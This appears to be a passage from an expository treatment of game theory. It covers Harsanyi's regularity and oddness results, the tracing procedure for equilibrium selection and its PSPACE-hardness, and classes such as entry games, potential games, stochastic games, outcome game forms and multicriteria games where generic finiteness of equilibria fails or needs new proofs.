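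In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Both players choosing each option with probability 1/3 is an equilibrium. With scissors as the reference strategy for both, $B$ has rows $(0, -3)$ and $(3, 0)$, and its determinant is 9. Since the determinant is nonzero and there are no unused strategies to check, the equilibrium is regular. Because the game is zero-sum, it therefore has no other equilibrium.

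In general games, the set of equilibria is usually not convex. In the coordination example, where both players get 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, the midpoint between the two pure equilibria has each player choosing A with probability 1/2. This is not an equilibrium, because each player would then prefer to choose A for certain.

### Selecting an equilibrium by following a path

When a game has several equilibria, we might want a theory that predicts one of them. We can't use the index to select between the two pure equilibria of the coordination example, since both have index +1. Harsanyi's path from the purely logarithmic game leads to one of the two, the distinguished equilibrium, in which both players choose A.

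In 1975, Harsanyi proposed a related method for this purpose, the tracing procedure. He and Reinhard Selten later made it a central part of their theory of equilibrium selection. It starts from a prior, a mixed profile $\pi$ that describes what everyone initially expects each player to do. For each $t$ from 0 to 1, player $i$'s payoff from a pure strategy $k$, when the others play as in $p$, is

$$(1-t)\,U_i(k, \pi_{-i}) + t\,U_i(k, p_{-i}).$$

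At $t = 0$, each player chooses a best reply to the prior. As $t$ grows, the players give more weight to what the others are doing, and at $t = 1$ they play the original game. The procedure selects the equilibrium at the end of the path that starts from the best replies to the prior. Herings and Peeters prove that for almost all games and priors, the solutions form finitely many arcs and loops, with a single starting point at $t = 0$. The path from that point therefore leads to exactly one equilibrium. The remaining arcs join the other equilibria in pairs, which proves again that the number of equilibria is odd. For exceptional games, Harsanyi and Selten used a version with logarithmic terms.

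The outcome depends on the prior. In the coordination example, suppose the prior has each player choosing A with probability $q$. If $q$ is above 1/3, A is the best reply and the players keep choosing it until $t = 1$. If $q$ is below 1/3, they choose B throughout. The mixed equilibrium separates the priors that lead to A from those that lead to B.

If the prior differs between the players, their initial choices may not match. Suppose the prior probability of choosing A is 0.2 for player 1 and 0.5 for player 2. Player 1's best reply is then A, and player 2's is B. As $t$ grows, each player gives more weight to the other's current choice. Player 2 gets $0.4(1-t) + 2t$ from A and $0.8(1-t)$ from B, so A becomes better at $t = 1/6$. Player 1 would not want to switch to B until $t = 1/3$, so player 2 switches first and the path ends with both choosing A. If the prior for player 2 is 0.35 instead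 of 0.5, player 1 only slightly prefers A at the start and switches to B first, at $t = 1/21$, so both end up choosing B.

A uniform prior depends on how we list the strategies. Suppose we replace B with three identical copies, so that the players get 1 if both choose any of the copies. A uniform prior now gives A a probability of only 1/4. Against this prior, the expected payoff is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for each copy of B, so the procedure leads away from A, even though the strategic problem is the same. Herings and Peeters point out that any algorithm that finds an equilibrium of almost every game also selects one, though usually an arbitrary one. A selection theory therefore needs a justification for its starting point. Harsanyi and Selten's theory includes rules for choosing the starting point, and applies the tracing procedure repeatedly to compare equilibria.

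*The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proves that finding the selected equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, even with a fixed prior and only two players. This means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. The problem remains this hard if each player starts with a dominant strategy, as the tracing procedure prescribes.

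The proof by Goldberg and colleagues starts from a graph with exponentially many vertices, each with at most one predecessor and one successor. The graph therefore consists of paths, loops and isolated vertices, as in the pairing proofs. A short program computes any vertex's neighbours, and we know one vertex where a path begins. Finding *any* other end of a path is equivalent to finding an equilibrium of a two-player game, and we can quickly check a proposed answer by looking at its neighbours. Finding the end of the particular path that begins at the known vertex is PSPACE-complete, and looking at the neighbours of a proposed answer does not show that it lies on that path. They translate this second problem into a game whose tracing path follows the path in the graph.

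In some examples of the general path-following method, the path switches between rising and falling $t$ exponentially many times. The equilibria that the Lemke–Howson algorithm can reach are equally hard to find, whichever label we allow to be missing. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) includes Herbert Scarf's algorithm for approximate equilibria among the path-following methods with this difficulty. These results concern the worst case, so the path may still be short in a particular game. But unless every PSPACE problem can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find the equilibrium at the end of the path in polynomial time for every game.

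## Games whose payoffs are tied together by their structure

Harsanyi's theorem does not settle whether games in a class of measure zero are regular. Many games belong to such a class because their description forces some payoffs to be equal or links them in another way. This is the main objection to relying on the theorem in applied work, and it arises even in a game with two moves.

### The entry game

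A firm (player 1) decides whether to enter a market that another firm (player 2, the incumbent) controls. If player 1 stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent either fights, which gives both firms −1, or accommodates, which gives both firms 1. Reinhard Selten made this game famous as one round of his chain-store paradox. We can draw it as a tree with three ends, or write it as a table in which the incumbent plans its reply in advance:

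| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

As Huttegger points out in *On the Relation Between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form*, the tree has six payoffs, while a 2×2 table has eight. The bottom row of the table always repeats the same pair of payoffs, because the incumbent's plan has no effect if nobody enters. Every table that comes from this tree therefore has a tie, and these tables lie in a six-dimensional subset of the eight-dimensional space of 2×2 games.

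Let $q$ be the probability that the incumbent fights. Player 1 expects $1 - 2q$ from entering and 0 from staying out. Entry with accommodation is a strict equilibrium, and it is the only equilibrium involving entry, because the incumbent's only best reply to any positive probability of entry is to accommodate, and player 1 then enters for certain. If player 1 stays out, the incumbent is indifferent, and staying out is a best reply whenever $q \ge 1/2$. The game therefore also has a continuum of equilibria in which player 1 stays out, one for each $q$ from 1/2 to 1.

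Small changes to the payoffs in the tree move the boundary at 1/2 but do not remove the continuum. Staying out is a best reply for an interval of values of $q$ unless it pays player 1 less than both kinds of entry. If we draw the six payoffs independently from one continuous distribution, staying out is the worst of player 1's three payoffs with probability 1/3, so the game has infinitely many equilibria with probability 2/3.

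Suppose instead that only one cell of the table changes, so that the incumbent gets 2.01 rather than 2 from planning to fight when player 1 stays out. The game then has a strict equilibrium in which player 1 stays out and the incumbent plans to fight with certainty, and a third equilibrium in which $q$ is 1/2 and player 1 enters with probability $0.01/2.01 \approx 0.005$. If the incumbent gets 1.99 instead, accommodating is always better and only the equilibrium with entry remains. Both tables are regular, but neither comes from the original tree. Van Damme therefore warns that the theorem "may be of limited value" for games that start out as trees.

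None of the equilibria without entry is perfect, because in each the incumbent threatens a reply it would not want to carry out. If player 1 enters by mistake with any positive probability, the incumbent's only best reply is to accommodate.

Huttegger studies what the continuum means for evolution. If we read the equilibrium equations as rates of change and write $x$ for the probability of entry, then $x$ changes at the rate $x(1-x)(1-2q)$ and $q$ at the rate $-2xq(1-q)$. At a point with no entry, the eigenvalues are $1 - 2q$ and 0. For $q$ above 1/2, a little entry dies out, but $q$ falls slightly as it does. Starting from $q = 0.9$ and 1% entry, play returns to no entry with $q$ at about 0.898. Because of the zero eigenvalue, the long-run behaviour depends on details of the adjustment rule, and a small change to the rule can replace the line of resting points with two isolated ones, or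 with none. But near a regular equilibrium with no eigenvalue on the imaginary axis, small changes to the rule leave the pattern of movement intact.

### Counting outcomes instead of strategies

One reply to the objection is to prove a new theorem within the special class. For trees, the new theorem has to count outcomes instead of strategy profiles. In the example, all the equilibria without entry lead to the same observable result, so there are only two equilibrium outcomes, no entry and entry with accommodation. An outcome distribution gives the probability of reaching each end of the tree. David Kreps and Robert Wilson proved in 1982 that, for generic payoffs at the ends of a tree, the equilibria produce finitely many outcome distributions. *Direct Proofs of Generic Finiteness of Nash Equilibrium Outcomes* (Govindan and Wilson, 2001) gives a short proof for trees with perfect recall,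 in which no player forgets what they once knew or did.

Counting equations only along the path of play shows why this works. At each decision that play reaches, every action in use except one reference action has one unknown probability and one indifference equation. These equations do not involve choices in unreached parts of the tree, since those choices cannot affect the payoff from an action in use. With perfect recall, the equations are independent conditions on the payoffs, so near any given solution we can solve them for some of the payoffs, as Harsanyi did for tables. By Sard's theorem, the probabilities along the path are then isolated for almost all payoffs. Probabilities off the path, such as $q$, only have to satisfy inequalities, so they can vary.

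The number of equilibrium outcomes need not be odd. The entry game has two, and still has two after any small change to the tree's payoffs. If the tree's six payoffs are drawn at random, the game has two equilibrium outcomes with probability 1/6 and one otherwise. Two outcomes are possible because the continuum of equilibria adds nothing to the sum of the indices. In the table, the strict equilibrium has index +1, so the continuum has index 0.

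Knowing that a game has finitely many equilibrium outcomes may also not be enough for an analyst. Suppose a subsidy raises player 1's payoff from accommodated entry from 1 to 2. Player 1 then expects $2 - 3q$ from entering, so entering is worthwhile if $q$ is below 2/3. The subsidy therefore brings about entry if the incumbent's threat had a probability of 0.6, but not if the probability was 0.9. Both situations had the same outcome before the subsidy, and the theorem does not distinguish them.

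### Potential games

In a potential game, whenever one player switches strategies, that player's payoff changes by a positive weight times the change in a single function, the potential. The potential is exact if all the weights are 1. In the simplest case, all players receive the same payoff, as in the coordination example.

For 2×2 games, let $g_A$ and $g_B$ again be player 1's gains from playing A instead of B against A and against B, and let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be player 2's. An exact potential exists if and only if

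$$g_A - g_B = h_A - h_B.$$

This equation defines a seven-dimensional slice, so Harsanyi's theorem does not determine whether any game in it is regular. In a weighted potential game, the two differences need only have the same sign or both be zero. Half of all 2×2 games with independent random payoffs meet this condition. Swenson and colleagues state that weighted potential games always have measure zero among all games, but this is true only for games larger than 2×2.

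Harsanyi's own construction does not work within this class. He solved each indifference equation for a payoff that occurs in no other equation, which is impossible if the players share their payoffs. Let $u_{jk}$ be the common payoff in row $j$ and column $k$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of the first row and the first column. If we follow Harsanyi and solve for $u_{21}$ and $u_{12}$, the two indifference equations are

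$$-q\,u_{21} + (1-q)\,u_{12} = (1-q)\,u_{22} - q\,u_{11},$$
$$(1-p)\,u_{21} - p\,u_{12} = (1-p)\,u_{22} - p\,u_{11}.$$

The determinant of the coefficients on the left is $p + q - 1$. When it is zero, as at $p = q = 1/2$, we cannot solve for these two payoffs. If we solve for $u_{11}$ and $u_{12}$ instead, the determinant is $-p$, which is never zero for a completely mixed profile.

In larger games, a single choice of payoffs need not work for every profile. Swenson and colleagues use only the signs of the coefficients to prove that the indifference equations are always independent conditions on the common payoffs, so some choice of payoffs works near each profile. They then cover the space of profiles with countably many small regions and apply Sard's theorem in each.

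They also restate regularity in terms of the potential. An equilibrium is regular exactly when it meets two conditions:

- *First order:* the potential changes at a nonzero rate if a player begins to shift probability to an unused strategy.
- *Second order:* the matrix of the potential's second derivatives, taken with respect to the free probabilities of the strategies in use, is non-singular.

The weights do not affect regularity, because each one only multiplies some rows of the Jacobian by a positive number. Therefore, almost all games in each of three classes (games with identical payoffs, exact potential games and weighted potential games) are regular, and Harsanyi's oddness theorem applies to them. "Almost all" is relative to the dimension of each class.

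### What regularity adds to learning in potential games

Regularity helps explain what happens when players in a potential game learn. In best-response dynamics, each player's mixed strategy moves continuously towards a current best reply. In the coordination example, the players choose A with probabilities $x$ and $y$. If both probabilities start above 1/3, A is the best reply for both players, so $x$ and $y$ increase at the rates $1 - x$ and $1 - y$, and their distances from 1 shrink like $e^{-t}$.

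Other starting points can lead to the mixed equilibrium. Suppose player 1 starts at $x = 1/2$ and player 2 at $y = 0$. Player 1 then moves towards B and player 2 towards A, so $x = \frac12 e^{-t}$ and $y = 1 - e^{-t}$. Both reach 1/3 at $t = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. There, every strategy is a best reply, so the dynamics allow the players to stay for any length of time and then leave towards A or towards B. The time to reach a pure equilibrium from this starting point is therefore unbounded.

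With $x$ above 1/3 and $y$ below it, this happens only on the line $2x + y = 1$. If the players start slightly off the line, either $x$ or $y$ crosses 1/3 first, and the players end up at a pure equilibrium. *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* (2017) proves that in regular potential games generally, the exceptional starting points have measure zero, and from all others the distance to a pure equilibrium shrinks exponentially. Christopher Harris had proved an exponential rate of convergence for zero-sum games and conjectured one for potential games.

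The result also covers the continuous-time version of fictitious play, in which each player replies to the past frequencies of the others' choices. *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2017) notes that a path that converges to a regular mixed equilibrium must reach it in finite time, as in the example. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley had conjectured that fictitious play always converges to a pure equilibrium in generic two-player potential games. Swenson and colleagues confirm this for the continuous-time version and any number of players, but only from almost all starting points. The starting point $(1/2, 0)$ shows that this exception is needed even in a regular game.

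### Games played over time

In a stochastic game, play moves between states. A strategy is Markov if it depends only on the current state, and a Markov perfect equilibrium is a profile of Markov strategies in which no player can gain by deviating, whatever the current state.

Each payoff now matters in many situations, since play can return to the same state again and again. For player $i$, let the vector $U_i$ contain the payoff for a single period in every state and for every combination of actions. Let $W_i$ contain the corresponding total payoffs, including the discounted future. If $T_\sigma$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state and combination of actions to the next under the strategies $\sigma$, then

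$$W_i = U_i + \delta_i T_\sigma W_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U_i = (I - \delta_i T_\sigma)\,W_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the discount factor, which is below 1. In equilibrium, the players' actions in each state form a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game with payoffs $W$. But $W$ itself depends on the strategies through an inverse matrix, so the indifference equations are no longer linear in each player's probabilities, and Harsanyi's construction does not apply directly.

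Doraszelski and Escobar solve this problem by noting that, for fixed strategies, $U_i$ and $W_i$ determine each other, so varying the period payoffs freely also varies the payoffs of the one-shot games freely. They then use the transversality theorem, a generalisation of Sard's theorem, to show that for almost all period payoffs, with transition probabilities and discount factors fixed, there are finitely many Markov perfect equilibria and all are regular. Hans Haller and Roger Lagunoff had already proved finiteness in 2000 with a different notion of regularity.

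Finiteness depends on the restriction to Markov strategies. Suppose two players repeat the coordination example forever. With only one state, a Markov strategy must be the same in every period, so there are three Markov perfect equilibria. But if strategies may depend on the date, the players can both follow any infinite sequence of As and Bs, regardless of what has happened before. Neither gains by deviating, because both playing A and both playing B are equilibria of the one-shot game. This gives uncountably many equilibria, and small changes to the period payoffs remove none of them.

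In other models, players choose a quantity, such as an amount of effort, instead of mixing over a finite list of actions. *Oddness of the number of Nash equilibria* (Bich and Fixary, 2024) proves an oddness theorem for large classes of polynomial payoff functions, with strategy sets described by polynomial equations and inequalities. The paper applies the theorem to network models of education, juvenile delinquency and research partnerships between firms. Earlier oddness proofs had covered only mixed strategies in finite games.

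### When several strategies lead to the same outcome

In an election, many combinations of votes elect the same candidate. If voters care only about who wins, these combinations must all give any given voter the same payoff. An outcome form is a table with an outcome in each cell instead of payoffs. It becomes a game when we assign each player a utility for each outcome.

Suppose three voters choose between X and Y by majority, and all of them prefer X. If all vote for Y, no single voter can change the result, so this is an equilibrium. If two vote for X, the third can vote for X with any probability, which gives a continuum of equilibria. But there are only two equilibrium outcomes, since either X wins or Y wins. *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms* (Govindan and McLennan, 2001) proved that every game form with two outcomes generically has finitely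 many equilibrium distributions over those outcomes. It also gave the first example of a game form for which this finiteness fails, with three players and six outcomes.

Litan, Marhuenda and Sudhölter (2014), in *Determinacy of Equilibrium in Outcome Game Forms*, give a counterexample with three players and only three outcomes, a, b and c. Player 1 has four strategies. With North or East, the outcome depends only on player 3, and with South or West, only on player 2. (I or II stands for the relevant player's first or second strategy.)

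| Player 1's choice | Relevant player | I | II |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Player 3 | a | c |
| East | Player 3 | b | a |
| South | Player 2 | a | c |
| West | Player 2 | b | a |

Player 1 thus chooses an opponent, then plays the same 2×2 form against either of them. Take the following utilities:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

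If players 2 and 3 both mix equally, player 1 gets 1/2 from each of the four strategies. Player 2 is indifferent only if player 1 plays South twice as often as West, and player 3 is indifferent only if player 1 plays East twice as often as North. Neither condition restricts the total probability $w$ that player 1 gives to South and West, so every $w$ between 0 and 1 gives an equilibrium. Player 2's expected payoff is $7/6 + w/6$ and player 3's is $4/3 - w/6$, so the equilibria differ in payoffs as well as strategies.

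In an ordinary table, we could break the tie by slightly raising player 1's payoff from playing against player 2. Here we can change only the utilities of a, b and c, which occur in both 2×2 forms in the same way, so player 1 remains indifferent between the two opponents. The continuum exists whenever every player ranks a first. Litan and colleagues show that the payoffs vary along it for an open set of utilities, so finiteness cannot hold for almost all utilities in this form.

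Two players are enough for a continuum of equilibrium outcome distributions. *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Bimatrix Game Forms* (2008) gives an example with three strategies for one player, four for the other, and four outcomes. Litan and colleagues prove that no smaller table can produce such an example, because generic finiteness holds if one player has at most two strategies or both have three. It also holds for three players with two strategies each. They also cite earlier work showing that two-player forms always have finitely many equilibrium *payoffs* for generic utilities, so the counterexample with varying payoffs needs a third player.

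### Players with more than one goal

Finiteness can also fail when all payoffs vary independently. In a multicriteria game, each player's payoff is a vector, whose entries might measure profit and safety. Under one common definition, a profile is an equilibrium if no player can improve on one criterion without doing worse on another. Suppose each player has two strategies, one better for profit and the other better for safety, whatever the other player does. Any change in a player's mix then improves one criterion and worsens the other, so every profile is an equilibrium. Since the comparisons are strict, this remains true after any small enough change in the payoffs.

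*On the genericity of the finite number of equilibria in multicriteria games* (De Marco, 2013) shows that the space of multicriteria games, in which players have several goals, contains balls where every game has uncountably many equilibria. Here the cause is the definition of equilibrium. If a player trades the goals off at a fixed rate, their payoff is a single number again, and Harsanyi's theorem applies to those numbers.

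### Any algebraic shape can occur

The forms that a continuum of equilibria can take are too varied for a simple list to cover all the special classes. In a two-player game, the completely mixed equilibria always form a convex set with flat sides because the indifference equations are linear, but three-player games have no such restriction. A real algebraic variety is the set of real solutions to some polynomial equations, such as a circle, a sphere or a curve that crosses itself. Datta's *Universality of Nash Equilibria* proves that every real algebraic variety is isomorphic to the set of completely mixed equilibria of some three-player game. The isomorphism may stretch the variety to fit among the probabilities, and may add free dimensions.

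The difficulty is that an indifference equation cannot contain the square of a probability. Datta gets around this by using other players' probabilities as copies or to store intermediate results. For a circle, five players with two strategies each suffice. Let $x$, $x'$, $y$, $y'$ and $w$ be the probabilities with which players 1 to 5 use their first strategy, and give the first strategy these advantages over the second:

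| Player | Advantage of the first strategy |
|---|---|
| 1 | $y - y'$ |
| 2 | $w - \frac12$ |
| 3 | $x - x'$ |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | $(x-\frac12)(x'-\frac12) + (y-\frac12)(y'-\frac12) - \frac1{16}$ |

No player's own probability occurs in that player's row, and no probability is squared, so we can choose payoffs that produce these expressions. For example, player 5's first strategy pays 7/16 if players 1 and 2 match and players 3 and 4 match, −1/16 if only one pair matches, and −9/16 if neither does. The second strategy pays 0. In a completely mixed equilibrium all the advantages are zero. Hence $x' = x$, $y' = y$, $w = 1/2$ and

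$$\left(x-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(y-\tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac1{16},$$

which is a circle of radius 1/4. Datta's general construction for three players would give them 3, 8 and 9 strategies for the same circle.

Suppose player 4 is a referee whose payoff never depends on their own choice. Only four indifference equations then restrict the five probabilities, and a closed curve of equilibria survives every small change to the other players' payoffs. If player 4's payoffs can vary too, a tiny bonus for playing their first strategy removes every completely mixed equilibrium. Datta observes that games of this kind can arise naturally when players interact only with their neighbours in a network, because each player's payoff then depends on only a few others.

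We can describe the exceptional set more precisely for small games. For three players with two strategies each, Litan and colleagues reduce the indifference equations to one quadratic equation in one probability, with coefficients of degree 3 in the payoffs. Its two roots merge when the discriminant is zero, which is an equation of degree 6 in the payoffs. In *A Vector Bundle Approach to Nash Equilibria*, Abo, Portakal and Sodomaco (2025) also count solutions that are not probabilities, and find that the exceptional games form a single surface of degree 6, with one dimension fewer than the space of games. This surface contains the Solan game, whose mixed equilibrium is a double root. At the surface's singular points, the solutions form a line, a conic or a cubic curve.

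### Which payoffs can vary?

Whether "almost all" is the right standard depends on where the payoffs come from. If an analyst estimates the profit in each cell of a pricing game separately, the errors are separate too, so an exact tie would be a coincidence and Harsanyi's theorem applies directly. In the entry game, the two payoffs for staying out describe the same event, so an error in one is also an error in the other. The only relevant changes are therefore changes to the payoffs in the game tree, which keep the two equal.

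A tie may also exist only because the model omits a small effect. If preparing to fight lowers the incumbent's payoff by 0.01 even when nobody enters, the payoff in the table is 1.99 instead of 2, and the only remaining equilibrium is entry with accommodation. This also changes the tree, because the incumbent must now prepare before it knows whether player 1 will enter. Similarly, if each of the three voters gets a tiny satisfaction from voting for the candidate they prefer, voting for X is always strictly better, and the equilibrium that elects Y disappears.
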